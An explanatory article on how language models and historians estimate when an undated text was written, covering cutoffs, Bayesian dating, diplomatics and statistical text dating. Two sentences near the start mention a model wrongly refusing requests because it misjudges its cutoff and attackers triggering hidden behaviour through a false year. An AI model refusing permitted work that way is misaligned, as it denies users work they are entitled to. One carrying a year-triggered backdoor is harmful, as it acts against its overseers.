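# Teaching language models to infer a document's date and their own position in time

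## What it means to date a text and to know one's own place in time

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it answer questions, summarise and write. Its learning stops at some date, but people keep using it for months or years afterwards. It may have to estimate when an undated text was written. It may also have to estimate its own position in time, meaning when its knowledge ends and what today's date probably is.

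Suppose a user gives an undated three-page report to a model with no clock or internet access, and asks when its author wrote it and whether that was before or after the model's training ended. The report compares small commercial language models and describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as the newest small model from the company Anthropic. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 4.5*, gives a release date of 15 October 2025, so the report is almost certainly no older than that. Suppose also that the model reading the report is a larger one, whose training data run to January 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. If those data cover the October release, the model can easily work out the earliest date, but the latest date is harder. The description of Haiku 4.5 stayed true until its successor came out in October 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and the model can't determine from data ending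 in January that this would take so long. The report could come from the last few months that the training data cover, or from any of the roughly eight months that followed.

Many facts, such as who is president, are true only for a time, so a model that mistakes the date can get them wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) points out that a model that is wrong about its own cutoff may refuse requests it ought to answer. If a researcher uses a model to date the documents in an archive, the model's errors carry over into any later work that relies on those dates. Safety testers also have to consider that an attacker could trigger a hidden behaviour by manipulating what year the model takes it to be.

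### Four dates for one text

A single text can have several dates, centuries apart. The Old English poem *Beowulf* is about roughly the early sixth century, since one of its kings, Hygelac, appears to be a historical ruler who died around 520. Its creation date, when it was composed, is disputed, with estimates from about 700 to about 1000. The surviving manuscript is a copy, which the British Library, its owner, dates to around 1000 in *Hwæt! Beowulf online* (2013). The fourth date is the date of reading, which was February 2013 for anyone who opened the library's scans when they went online.

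A web page can have four different dates associated with it. For example, someone might write an essay in 1999 about the 1969 Moon landing, a program collecting training data might copy it in 2022, and a user might paste it into a chatbot in 2026. Dating the essay means identifying its creation date, 1999. Software that counted the years mentioned in the text might give 1969 instead, and software that used the file's timestamp might give 2022.

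Archivists have long made this distinction. The Society of American Archivists' *2.4 Date (Required)* ties the date of creation to an act, such as writing a letter or drawing a map, and has cataloguers record the date of a reproduction elsewhere in the description. It also allows for papers that an office assembled long after their authors wrote them, for instance to support a legal action. A model's training data resemble such a file. No document in the file can be newer than the date of assembly, but that date gives very little other information about when any one document was written.

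### How a model is made, and why its knowledge stops

A language model contains a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights, which store whatever the model has learned. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If a base model is given a message from someone who feels overwhelmed at work, it may continue writing the message rather than reply to it. According to an explainer from the University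 of New Mexico, the model is doing what it was trained to do, since nothing has marked the text as a conversation.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, which changes its weights again. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts and answers, and often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

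After that, the weights stay fixed. The developer runs copies of them, and conversations don't alter the copies. A model could discuss this morning's election result with a million people and still have learned nothing about it by the evening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts as ways to keep a large model current without repeating pre-training. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, which will also go out of date, while a database adds recent text to the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged.

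An easier remedy is the system prompt, text that the developer or operator places before a conversation and that often includes the date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company supplies the current date this way at the start of every conversation in its web and mobile apps. These prompts do not apply to its API, which other developers' software uses to reach the model. There, a model may have no date unless the other developer provides one, as with the model that had the undated report.

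One such prompt, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), illustrates how much a prompt may need to add to what a model learned in training. In the version of 9 November 2026, Anthropic says the model's knowledge is reliable until the end of May 2026, leaves a slot for the current date, and asks the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date. Anthropic also included a notice that two of its other models were suspended that June under US export controls. The suspension came after the training data ended, so the notice is the model's only source for it, and Anthropic instructs the model to confirm that it happened and not deny it.

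### Cutoff, release and use

The stated cutoff is the date at which a developer says a model's training data end. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model shows knowledge of a given subject or source. It is often earlier than the stated cutoff and can vary by subject. For example, a model might be well informed about a football league up to the spring but about a branch of tax law only up to the previous autumn. The developer releases the model some time later. The present date is the real date on which someone is using the model, and it moves forward every day while the other dates stay fixed.

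Anthropic publishes two cutoffs for each model. The first is the date its training data end. The second is the "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". This date is close to an effective cutoff for all subjects combined, but it is the developer's own statement and does not show how the cutoff differs between subjects.

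| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Release | Retirement no sooner than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 15 October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2027 |

In these three cases, roughly two to four months passed between the end of the training data and release. The gap can be much wider when measured from the reliable cutoff. Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff was more than seven months before its release and more than nineteen months before its earliest possible retirement. Some models stay in use for far longer. Anthropic's help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5, which came out nearly three years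 after that date. The present date is therefore unlikely to be the cutoff date, because the model had not yet been released to the public then.

### Probabilities over dates

When the evidence does not settle a date, archivists can use forms the Society of American Archivists offers, such as "1892 or 1893", "approximately 1925" and "after 1867 January 5". A probability distribution expresses the same kind of uncertainty numerically, by giving each candidate date a probability so that the total is 100%.

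For the undated report on small models, a distribution with invented figures might put almost no probability before 15 October 2025, 45% from then to the end of January 2026, 25% on February to April, 15% on May to July, and 15% on anything later. The most likely period falls before the end of the model's training data, but the periods after that point add up to 55%. If a user asks "before or after?", the model should therefore answer "after, by a narrow margin". Answering only "December 2025" would suggest the opposite.

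Bayes's rule tells a reasoner how to change such a distribution when a new piece of evidence arrives:

P(date | evidence) = P(evidence | date) × P(date) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". P(date) is the prior, the probability of a date before seeing the evidence. P(evidence | date) is the likelihood, the chance of finding this evidence in a text from that date. Multiplying the two for each candidate date and adding up the products gives P(evidence). Dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior, the probability of each date given the evidence.

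Suppose the report can only be from December 2025, before the end of the model's data, or June 2026, after it. People tend to paste in recent documents, and nobody outside the company could have used this model before June 2026, so let the prior be 25% for December and 75% for June. The model recognises every product that the report compares. Say the chance of this is 90% if the report is from December, but only 10% if it is from June, since new products appear all the time. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for December and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for June. Dividing each by their sum, 0.3, gives 75% for December and 25% for June, the reverse of the prior.

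If the report had named even one unfamiliar product, the likelihoods would have been 10% and 90%, and the probability of December would have fallen to just under 4%. To reason like this, the model only has to detect that a name is unfamiliar, so it needs no information about products released after January.

The rule works the same way for a hundred candidate months as for two, and for several clues in succession. But a reasoner may multiply the clues' likelihoods only if the clues are independent given the date. Five product names that the author copied from one press release are closer to one clue than to five. The arithmetic is easy, but the 90% and the 10% were arbitrary, and most of the difficulty in dating real documents is finding defensible numbers to replace them.

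### When the document is the model's own memory

Dating a text means weighing both what it mentions and what it leaves out. For example, Anthropic's help article on training data has no visible date, but it lists Claude Fable 5, which points to a date no earlier than about June 2026. It doesn't list Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests that nobody had revised the article since that model came out on 1 September. The omission is weaker evidence, because editors can be slow to update an article. Historians call a firm earliest limit a terminus post quem and a firm latest limit a terminus ante quem, and a missing name alone rarely establishes a terminus ante quem.

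A model can apply the same reasoning to itself, treating its own memory as the document. If it can describe events from December 2025, its training data reach at least that far. If its memory contains the fact that the football World Cup was due to begin in June 2026 but not who won, the data probably stop before the final. Scheduled events are useful because they show that a result is missing. Most missing information leaves no such sign, so the model can't detect its absence.

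A historian can read a letter from beginning to end, but a model can only query its memory and see what comes back. If it recalls nothing about an event, the event may have happened after the training cutoff, or the training data may have contained little about it. Even a perfect reading of its memory would show only when the training data ended, not how long ago that was, so the resulting date would be wrong for many purposes.

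In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) calls beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs". He describes a professor who correctly believes that a department meeting starts at noon, but who sits still in his office at noon until he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*. In another of Perry's examples, two lost campers trust the same guidebook and would mark all the same sentences in it as true, but disagree about where they are standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* describes self-locating beliefs as difficult or impossible to characterise without words like "now" and "here", whose reference depends on when and where they are used.

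Two copies of one model running a year apart have identical weights, but the right answer to "what is today's date?" differs by a year, so the weights alone can't determine it. At most, they can support a guess about how long models usually remain in use. Anything more specific has to come from a system prompt, a search tool or the conversation. The undated report is part of that conversation. If its author wrote it in April 2026, today is April 2026 or later, and an unfamiliar product name in it would be evidence that both the report and the present come after the end of the model's training.

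## How historians and archivists date an undated document

About 95% of English charters (formal grants of land or rights) from 1066 to 1307 have no date, according to Gervers, Tilahun and colleagues (2018) in *The Dating of Undated Medieval Charters*. Their project at the University of Toronto estimates the missing dates statistically. A historian dating a document by hand finds the dates that each clue allows and keeps those that fit all the clues.

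### Originals, copies and written dates

Before using any clue, the historian has to know whether the document is an original or a copy. *Clues from the Past* (Walters, 2026) describes this from the point of view of a Library of Congress conservator, who works out how a document was made to tell its original state from the effects of later use. The material and handwriting of a copy, such as the *Beowulf* manuscript, date only the copy, though the text can't be newer than the copy.

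A single parchment can contain two texts composed centuries apart. According to *Diplomatics*, a handbook on medieval documents (Gallo, 2024), rulers often confirmed a predecessor's grant, and from the thirteenth century clerks usually copied the whole of the old grant into the new one.

The next step is to read any written date and convert it to the modern calendar. Medieval clerks might count years from a pope's coronation, from 38 BC (in Spain) or from the supposed creation of the world in 5508 BC (in Byzantium). Many also gave the indiction, the year's place in a repeating fifteen-year cycle. Under Gallo's rule, the indiction is the remainder when the year plus 3 is divided by 15. For 1265, dividing 1268 by 15 leaves 8, so 1265 was an eighth indiction. The years 1250 and 1280 were also eighth indictions, so a historian needs other evidence, such as the king's name, to choose between them.

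The cycle also began on different days in different places. Under the Greek system it began on 1 September, and under the papal system on 25 December. A letter from October 1264 therefore belongs to the eighth indiction by Greek reckoning but the seventh by papal. Even a correctly converted date can be wrong, since clerks made copying errors and sometimes dated a document before the act it recorded took place.

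### Earliest and latest possible dates

If a document has no usable written date, historians look for an earliest limit, the terminus post quem, and a latest limit, the terminus ante quem. The earliest limit comes from the most recent datable thing the writer shows knowledge of. When Isaac Newton took notes on alchemical books, for example, he usually recorded the work and page. Historians can use those references to fix an earliest date for some of his undated manuscripts, according to the Science History Institute's *Chasing the Clues in Isaac Newton's Manuscripts*. The newest book he cites sets the limit. The latest limit might come from a dated copy, a dated work that quotes the text, or a mention of a living person who died soon afterwards.

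In the University of Nottingham's *Undated Documents*, archivists use both limits to date a French satirical verse about Lords Halifax, Bentinck and Danby. George Savile became Lord Halifax in 1668, so the verse is no older than that. Thomas Osborne was Earl of Danby from 1674 to 1689, which narrows the interval to those years. The content places the verse after William III came to power, and the poet doesn't call Bentinck by his later title, Earl of Portland, which suggests he didn't yet hold it. The archivists conclude that the verse was written between December 1688 and February 1689.

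For the last limit, the archivists assume that Bentinck received his title at the coronation of William and Mary in February 1689. The couple accepted the throne that month but were crowned on 11 April. If Bentinck did receive his title at the coronation, the verse could be two months later than the archivists allow. Because the archivists wrote down their reasons, anyone can find the mistake and adjust the interval.

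Language, handwriting, formulas, offices, names and materials can all narrow an interval further. A date in a watermark gives only the earliest possible date, since paper can be stored for years before use. Handwriting can give a precise date when the writer is well known. According to *Handwriting Example*, a teaching page on old scripts, experts date John Milton's own copy of his poem "Lycidas" to between 1637 and 1639. The earlier limit comes from the content, and the later one from his use of a Greek form of the letter *e*, which scholars know he had given up by then. An anonymous clerk's hand is much less helpful because scripts didn't change at a regular pace and each writing office had its own style, as the website Medieval Writings points out. A clerk who learned to write in 1210 might also have used much the same hand in 1250.

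The historian then tests the proposed interval by checking the document for anachronisms, such as words, facts or objects that did not yet exist at the supposed date. One anachronism is enough to rule out an early date, as long as it was part of the original text.

### Diplomatics

The study of the form of official documents is called diplomatics, from "diploma", an old word for such a document. It grew out of seventeenth-century property disputes in which people relied on old charters that might not be genuine. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck argued that many charters of the Merovingians, the early kings of the Franks, were false. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk in Paris, responded in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which founded the discipline.

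According to Gallo, Mabillon examined both external features, such as the material and the script, and internal ones, such as the language and the order of the parts. He also explained that these features vary because different places and periods produced documents differently. An odd formula in a charter is suspicious only if clerks in the same office were not using it at the time, so a historian dating the charter has to compare it with reliably dated ones from that office.

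Most medieval documents have an opening, a main part and a closing. In the opening, the clerk may call on God and name the sender and the recipient. The main part contains the decision, often with reasons, and the closing has the signatures and the date. Clerks used set phrases in each part, and the phrases changed over time.

The rhythm of sentences can also help date a document. The *cursus* was a set of patterns of stressed and unstressed syllables for ending sentences. The papal chancery, the pope's writing office, used it from the fourth century until about 600 and again from the late eleventh century to the fifteenth, so a papal document that uses it could date from either period. Papal clerks used it so regularly around 1200 that a supposed papal letter from that time is suspect without it.

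### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

Lorenzo Valla's attack on the Donation of Constantine, written in 1440, is the classic use of anachronism. In the Donation, the Roman emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I and his successors power over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth. Valla had a motive to doubt it, since he was secretary to a king who was disputing Italian territory with the pope. Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same arguments about seven years earlier, but Valla's case was fuller, and he was the first to make effective use of changes in the meaning of words.

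Christopher Coleman's notes to his translation, *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922), compare Valla's objections with what later scholars found.

| Detail in the Donation | Valla's objection | What it implies about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Constantinople is one of four leading bishoprics | The city was still called Byzantium, and Constantine had not yet planned the new one | The writer lived after Constantine founded the city and after its bishop gained that rank |
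| "Satraps" approve the decree alongside the Senate | He had never read of a Roman satrap | Romans used the word for high officials only in the mid-eighth century |
| The emperor gives away his *banna* (banners) | He could not find out what the word meant | Better copies have *banda*, an eighth-century word for flags |
| *Seu* joins things that belong together | In classical Latin it means "or" | Eighth-century writers often used it to mean "and" |
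| "We decree that" has the construction *decernimus quod* | Uneducated people of his own time wrote like this | The wording is later than Constantine, but how much later is unclear |
| Constantine and Gallicanus are both consuls for the fourth time | It would be strange for both to reach a fourth term together | No such consulship is known, so the written date is false, but this does not reveal the true one |

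The mention of Constantinople is the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of good Latin. The forger had forgotten that the city could not yet be a bishopric, since the emperor announces later in the same document that he is going to build it.

Some of Valla's other arguments were weaker. As part of what he called the "mortal blow", he quoted a letter in which Sylvester's predecessor describes Constantine's gifts to the Church, but that letter is also a forgery. He argued that a leper would never have accepted a consulship, which is a guess about how a sick emperor would behave. He also worked from a poor copy. He ridiculed the forger for describing the people as subject to the Roman church, but in better copies they are subject to Constantine's rule. He took another word to mean "harlots" where a better copy has "guards". These errors came from copyists, so they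 don't help date the forgery.

Valla wanted to prove that the text was not from Constantine's time, so he didn't need to find its real date. He mocked the forger's use of *seu* without noticing that it was a clue to the period. Later scholars did notice, and they found that much of the wording matched eighth-century Italian documents, particularly the letters of Pope Paul I, who reigned from 757 to 767. Coleman therefore gives those years as the most probable date. The terminus ante quem comes from the Pseudo-Isidorian Decretals, a collection of forgeries from about 847 to 853 that includes the Donation.

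Fried (2007), in *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini*, questions whether an anonymous forger's language can settle the date, and argues for a later origin among Frankish churchmen. The doubt is reasonable, because a forger in the 830s with access to Paul's letters could have copied his phrases. The likeness is therefore good evidence that the text is no earlier than the mid-eighth century, but much weaker evidence that it is no later. The firm interval is about a hundred years, and Paul's ten-year reign is a probable date within it.

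Coleman's notes also show how to date Valla's treatise from its contents. Valla refers to a killing in March 1440, so he finished the treatise after that. He addresses Pope Eugenius IV as a living man, so he wrote it before Eugenius died in February 1447. Coleman uses a passage about an event of 1434 to place the writing in 1439 or 1440. Together, these clues date the treatise to between March and December 1440.

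### Dating a letter from four clues

Suppose an archivist has an original letter from a woman in London. It has the heading "Tuesday, 12 March" but no year.

1. The writer describes a concert at the Crystal Palace in Sydenham, which opened there on 10 June 1854. Interval: 10 June 1854 onwards.
2. She hopes that Prince Albert will visit her brother's school in the spring. Albert died on 14 December 1861, and Londoners knew within a day. Interval: 10 June 1854 to 15 December 1861.
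3. She complains about the prime minister, Lord Palmerston. He held that office from February 1855 to February 1858 and again from June 1859 until 1865. Interval: February 1855 to February 1858, or June 1859 to 15 December 1861.
4. In those two periods, 12 March fell on a Tuesday only in 1861. Interval: 12 March 1861.

The archivist can catalogue the letter under that date, but should add that the year depends on the weekday, which people sometimes get wrong. The date fell on a Monday in 1855 and 1860 and on a Wednesday in 1856, so an error of one day would allow those three years as well. If someone later finds a reason to distrust the heading, the two periods from the third step remain valid.

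The second clue also depends on where the writer was. In 1861 news took weeks to reach India, so someone in Calcutta could have written hopefully about Albert's plans in early January 1862.

### The argument from silence

A writer who doesn't mention an event may have been writing before it happened. Historians call this the argument from silence. Its strength depends on how likely a later author would have been to mention the event. Call that probability *m*. An author writing before the event certainly doesn't mention it, while one writing afterwards fails to mention it with probability 1 − *m*. Bayes's rule then gives:

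P(before | silence) = P(before) ÷ [P(before) + P(after) × (1 − *m*)]

Suppose two documents from London are each equally likely to date from November 1861 or January 1862, and neither mentions Albert's death. The first is a long letter by one of Queen Victoria's ladies-in-waiting about life at Windsor Castle. If she had written it in January, there might be a 95% chance that she would have mentioned the death. The probability that the letter dates from November is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. The second document is a tailor's bill. Perhaps 2% of tailor's bills from January would mention the death, so the probability of November rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

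To estimate *m*, the historian asks whether a later author would have known of the event, whether that author would have had reason to mention it in this kind of text, and whether the passage would have survived. Suppose the chances are 90%, 50% and 80%, each given the one before. Multiplying them gives an *m* of 36%. If the earlier date started at 50%, the document's silence about the event raises it to only 61%. Further silences may add very little because they are often not independent. A cookery writer, for example, might leave out ten battles because none of them is relevant to cooking.

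Valla argued from silence in several ways. He owned many gold coins of Constantine and later emperors, and reasoned that popes who had ruled Rome would have issued coins too, but no one had reported seeing such a coin. The argument is good because rulers usually issued coins and coins survive well. He also cited Eutropius, a historian who lived under Constantine's sons and wrote that the Romans had never given up any territory before a treaty with Persia in the 360s. That is hard to reconcile with a gift of the whole West. Both arguments show that the popes never received the territory, but not when the forger wrote the document.

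According to *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, the scholar John Lange concluded that such arguments can suggest an answer but never prove it, and that someone who knows the evidence must judge each one separately. The formula supports the first point, because some chance of a later date remains unless *m* is 100%. The calculation is trivial, but choosing *m* takes expertise because it requires judging what people of a particular time and place would have written.

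### Insertions, imitation and circular dating

Old features in a text are usually weaker evidence of its date than new ones, because writers can repeat or imitate anything from the past. Early-looking wording therefore rarely rules out a late date. But a single word can rule out any date before it was coined, unless someone added it to the text afterwards.

Gallo describes cases in which the original and the copy are both genuine, but someone later inserted a clause that changes the document's meaning. If a monk added a clause in 1250 to a charter from 1150, its mention of a king from the 1240s dates the clause and not the charter. The Donation was a later insertion in Gratian's *Decretum*, a twelfth-century collection of church law, and Valla pointed out that the oldest copies don't contain it. Comparing copies is the best way to find insertions. If only one copy survives, the historian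 may have to date each passage separately.

Formulas can make a text look older than it is. Clerks and notaries worked from books of model documents, and when they renewed a grant they often repeated its wording. Even a list of the furniture in a rented room might come from a model and not match what was there. A ninth-century phrase in a charter therefore shows only that the charter is no older than the phrase.

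Some later copyists imitated old handwriting to make their work look old, without meaning to deceive anyone. Forgers, who did mean to deceive, borrowed heavily from genuine documents, so forgeries are rarely false throughout. Gallo advises historians to judge a forgery sentence by sentence and to ask why someone needed it. The answer can help date the forgery, since people tend to forge a title to land when someone is threatening to take the land.

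Circular dating is harder to notice because each step looks reasonable. Some of Mabillon's eighteenth-century successors chose documents they believed to be genuine and turned the features of those documents into general rules. Gallo calls this a vicious cycle, since the rules could only confirm what the scholars already believed.

The same thing can happen with handwriting. Suppose an archive has ten charters in one style of script. One has a written date of 1120, and scholars have dated the other nine to about 1120 because their script matches. When an eleventh charter in that script turns up, all ten seem to support dating it to about 1120, but nine of those dates were inferred from the tenth. If the dated charter turns out to be a copy made in 1180, in the ordinary script of that time, all eleven dates are wrong. To avoid this error, scholars can look for charters dated by something other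 than script, such as the officials they name, and count only those as evidence. Anyone who trains a computer program on dated documents, as researchers now do with papyri, has to make the same check, or the program will learn the wrong dates.

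## Calculating a date from the words of a text

A historian who finds the word "wireless" in an undated magazine article might guess that it dates from the 1920s. A computer program can make a similar guess by counting how often the word occurs in articles with known dates. De Jong, Rode and Hiemstra were among the first to date documents this way, using a few years of Dutch newspapers (*Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text*, 2005). Kumar, Lease and colleagues later applied the idea to a timeline of nearly six thousand years (*Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, 2012).

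### From word counts to probabilities

The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the timeline into bins, such as single years or decades.
2. Pool the dated texts from each bin and work out each word's rate, meaning its share of all the words in that bin.
3. For each bin, multiply together the rates of all the words in the undated text. The product is the bin's likelihood.
4. Apply Bayes's rule, multiplying each likelihood by the bin's prior and dividing by the total.

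Suppose the magazine article can only come from the 1900s, the 1920s or the 1940s, and that all three are equally likely at the start. The table uses invented rates for two of the article's words. Only the ratios between the decades' rates matter, because any factor shared by all three cancels in the final division.

| | 1900s | 1920s | 1940s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rate of "wireless" | 1 | 6 | 3 |
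| Relative rate of "aeroplane" | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Product | 2 | 30 | 6 |
| Probability (product ÷ 38) | 5% | 79% | 16% |

The prior can change the result considerably. Kumar and colleagues set it according to the number of their training texts in each bin. If the archive holding the article had four times as many papers from the 1940s as from either of the other decades, the probability of the 1940s would rise from 16% to 43%, and that of the 1920s would fall to 54%.

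Narrower bins allow a more precise date, but each contains fewer words to count. Kumar and colleagues got their best results with ten-year bins for biographies and short stories, and with fifty-year bins for Wikipedia's brief lists of events in each year.

A real article has hundreds of words, and some of them will be missing from the dated texts in one bin or another. A missing word has a rate of zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, however well the other words fit. But the word may be missing only because the sample was small. Researchers therefore smooth the rates, for example by mixing in the word's rate across the whole collection:

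smoothed rate = λ × rate in the bin + (1 − λ) × rate in the whole collection

The best λ Kumar and colleagues found for biographies was 0.999, which gives the whole collection very little weight, but enough to keep the rate above zero. In *Improving Temporal Language Models For Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents*, Kanhabua and Nørvåg filled some gaps in the counts based on how people use particular words. "Olympic Games" recurs every four years, so if a sample contains the phrase in 1996 and 2004 but not in 2000, their method gives 2000 the lower of the two neighbouring counts.

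Smoothing also weakens the terminus post quem. A newly coined word makes earlier years improbable rather than impossible, and enough old-fashioned words elsewhere in the text can outweigh it. This is useful if a later copyist added the word, but otherwise it can override decisive evidence.

De Jong and colleagues used a score in place of the product:

score(text, bin) = sum over words of [share of the text × log(rate in the bin ÷ rate in the whole collection)]

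A word raises a bin's score if it is more common there than in the whole collection, and lowers it if it is rarer. Kanhabua and Nørvåg give the example of "tsunami", which would favour 2004 and 2005 in a collection where the word was very frequent in those years. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so with equal priors and the same smoothed rates, the score ranks the bins in the same order as the four steps. The score isn't a probability, so it identifies the best bin but not how much better that bin is than the next.

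### Counting one clue twice

The 79% in the example depends on "wireless" and "aeroplane" being independent clues once the decade is fixed. Suppose instead that both come from one passage about radio sets for pilots. An author writing on that subject would almost certainly use both words, whatever the decade. The second word then adds nothing, and "wireless" alone gives 10% for the 1900s, 60% for the 1920s and 30% for the 1940s. The best guess is still the 1920s, but the chance that it is wrong rises from 21% to 40%.

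To do the calculation properly, the program would multiply by the rate of "aeroplane" among texts from each decade that contain "wireless". If that rate is the same in all three decades, it cancels out and the answer stays at 60%. If it is still slightly higher in the 1920s, the answer falls between 60% and 79%. Few collections are large enough to give these rates for every combination of words, so most programs multiply the separate rates anyway.

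Repeated words cause the same problem. If the article uses "wireless" five times and the program counts each use as a new clue, the probability of the 1920s rises to 97% and that of the 1900s falls to about 1 in 8,000. But someone describing a wireless set in 1908 would have repeated the word too.

A long document may have thousands of words on only a few subjects, so multiplication tends to produce extreme probabilities. Tilahun, Feuerverger and Gervers (2012), in *Dating medieval English charters*, accept that their independence assumption is untrue, but note that in some statistical problems ignoring dependence leaves the estimate sound and mainly affects its variance. In the wireless example, the best decade stays the same and only the confidence is wrong. A date from word counts can therefore be much more trustworthy than the probability attached to it, unless someone has checked such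 probabilities against texts of known date.

### The period a text is about

Before testing their method, Kumar and colleagues removed all the dates and numbers they could find from the texts, leaving ordinary words and names. On Wikipedia biographies of people who lived between 3800 BC and AD 2010, their best model had a median error of 22 years. It estimated the midpoint of each person's life, not the date the biography was written. The program had learned its rates by adding each biography to every bin that the person's life overlapped. With 25-year bins, for example, a biography of Abraham Lincoln (1809–1865) would count towards three.

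Wikipedia began in 2001, and these biographies come from a copy made in September 2010, so they were all written within about ten years of each other. A program that correctly dated Lincoln's biography to 2005 would have scored an error of 168 years in this test.

The same researchers estimated the publication dates of short stories from 1798 to 2008, which is closer to finding a creation date. The median error on 345 test stories was 19 years and the mean was 23, compared with a mean of 37 for always guessing a year near the middle of the range. The program still used the rates it had learned from biographies, all written in the twenty-first century. It presumably worked because most authors fill their stories with the objects and manners of their own time, so it would probably misdate a historical novel.

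Uneven training data caused some larger errors, which Kumar and colleagues call "time warps". Their program placed several lists of events from about AD 150 to 250 in the second century BC. The lists contained words such as "Roman", "Han" and "dynasty", which fit both periods. But the few biographies from the earlier period were nearly all about Greek, Roman and Chinese figures, so these words made up a larger share of the words in that period's bins.

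### Using the years that a text mentions

A method that dates a text by counting its words treats a year like any other word, so an article that mentions 2000 looks like an article from 2000. *Labeling Documents with Timestamps* (Chambers, 2012) gives the example of a *New York Times* article about the new Hayden Planetarium, "which does not officially open until February 2000". A reader can infer that the article was written before then, probably in 1999, which is correct.

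Chambers used such expressions in two ways. One was to give a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, information about the grammar around each year. This included the word that governs the year, such as "since" in "since 1999", and the tense of the nearby verb.

The other method was to train a separate classifier to judge whether each year mentioned was before, after or the same as the year of writing. The training examples required no extra work, because every article in the collection had a date. In an article from 1997, "in the year 2000" mentions a later year. Chambers replaced the number with a placeholder so that the program would treat "in the year 2003" in the same way. This classifier was right about 92% of the time.

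Each of these judgements favours a range of dates. For the planetarium article, the first classifier gave high probabilities to 1999 and 2001. The article cannot date from 2001 if 2000 was still in the future when it was written, so the second classifier's judgement moves probability to the earlier years. Chambers combined the two classifiers, giving the second almost twice the weight of the first.

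In *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks*, Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) looked at articles whose dates have to be calculated from the text. In their example, an article mentions 1995 and something that happened "four years after", so the article's correct date is 1999. Earlier systems tended to predict dates close to 1995.

Their system, NeuralDater, is a neural network that first represents each word together with its neighbours. It then passes information along the grammatical links in each sentence, so that the subject can affect the representation of its verb even if several words separate them. Another program identifies events and time expressions and works out which come before, after, during or at the same time as others. NeuralDater also passes information along these time links, which include the document's unknown date as one of the linked points, and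 gives a probability for each possible year.

The table shows how often each method named the exact year of a news article.

| Method | *New York Times*, ten years between 1995 and 2006 | Associated Press, 1995–2010 | *New York Times*, 1987–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rates, as in de Jong and colleagues | 24.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Classifier using single words | 45.1% | not tested | not tested |
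| Combined model of Chambers | 53.4% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| NeuralDater, by Vashishth and colleagues | not tested | 64.1% | 58.9% |

The largest improvement in the first column, from 24% to 45%, came from a classifier that adjusted the weights of all the words together to fit the known dates, instead of estimating each word's rate separately. It could split the weight between words that usually occur together, which made it less likely to count one clue twice. Time expressions, names and the before-or-after judgements then added about eight more points.

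The first stage of NeuralDater, which represents words in context, reached 58.6% accuracy on the Associated Press articles without the links for grammar and time. About half of the full model's lead over Chambers's model therefore came from this stage, and the rest from the links.

The results in different columns are hard to compare. News organisations often reprint stories, and Chambers found that more than 10% of the *New York Times* documents in the collection were exact or near duplicates of others. Chambers took the test articles from different months than the training articles to keep copies of a story from appearing in both sets. Vashishth and colleagues divided their articles at random, so copies could appear in both sets and could make every method in the last two columns look more accurate than it would be on new stories.

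All these tests also used articles from years that the training data covered. According to Vashishth and colleagues, NeuralDater had trouble with events outside those years, with articles that mentioned several misleading dates, and with minor local incidents when the text gave no date.

### Medieval charters

Charters are a good subject for statistical dating because their formulas changed over time. For example, grants for the souls of "my friends living and dead" (*amicorum meorum vivorum et mortuorum*) were made between 1150 and 1240. The greeting "to French and English" died out after England lost Normandy in 1204.

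Tilahun and colleagues used 3,353 Latin charters from Toronto's DEEDS project (Documents of Early England Data Set). Historians had dated each charter to within a year. The researchers standardised the spelling, replaced every number with the same symbol, and then divided each charter into overlapping phrases of one to four words.

They calculated a smooth curve showing how each phrase's rate changed over time, instead of using separate bins. Charters from nearby years counted for more than those from distant ones. To date a charter, they multiplied the rates of all its phrases for each year and chose the year with the highest product. The method assigned the year 1307 to an 87-word charter written in 1299.

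Two-word phrases worked best. On 326 charters that the program had not used before, the mean error was 9 years and the median was 6. Giving every charter the average date of the training set would have produced a mean error of 37 years and a median of 25. Longer phrases are more distinctive but rarer, and with four-word phrases the mean error rose to about 12 years, the same as with single words.

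The researchers also used the phrases missing from a charter as evidence of its date, by including the probability that each would be absent in a given year. This made almost no difference, because any given phrase is so rare that a 200-word charter would be likely to lack it in any year.

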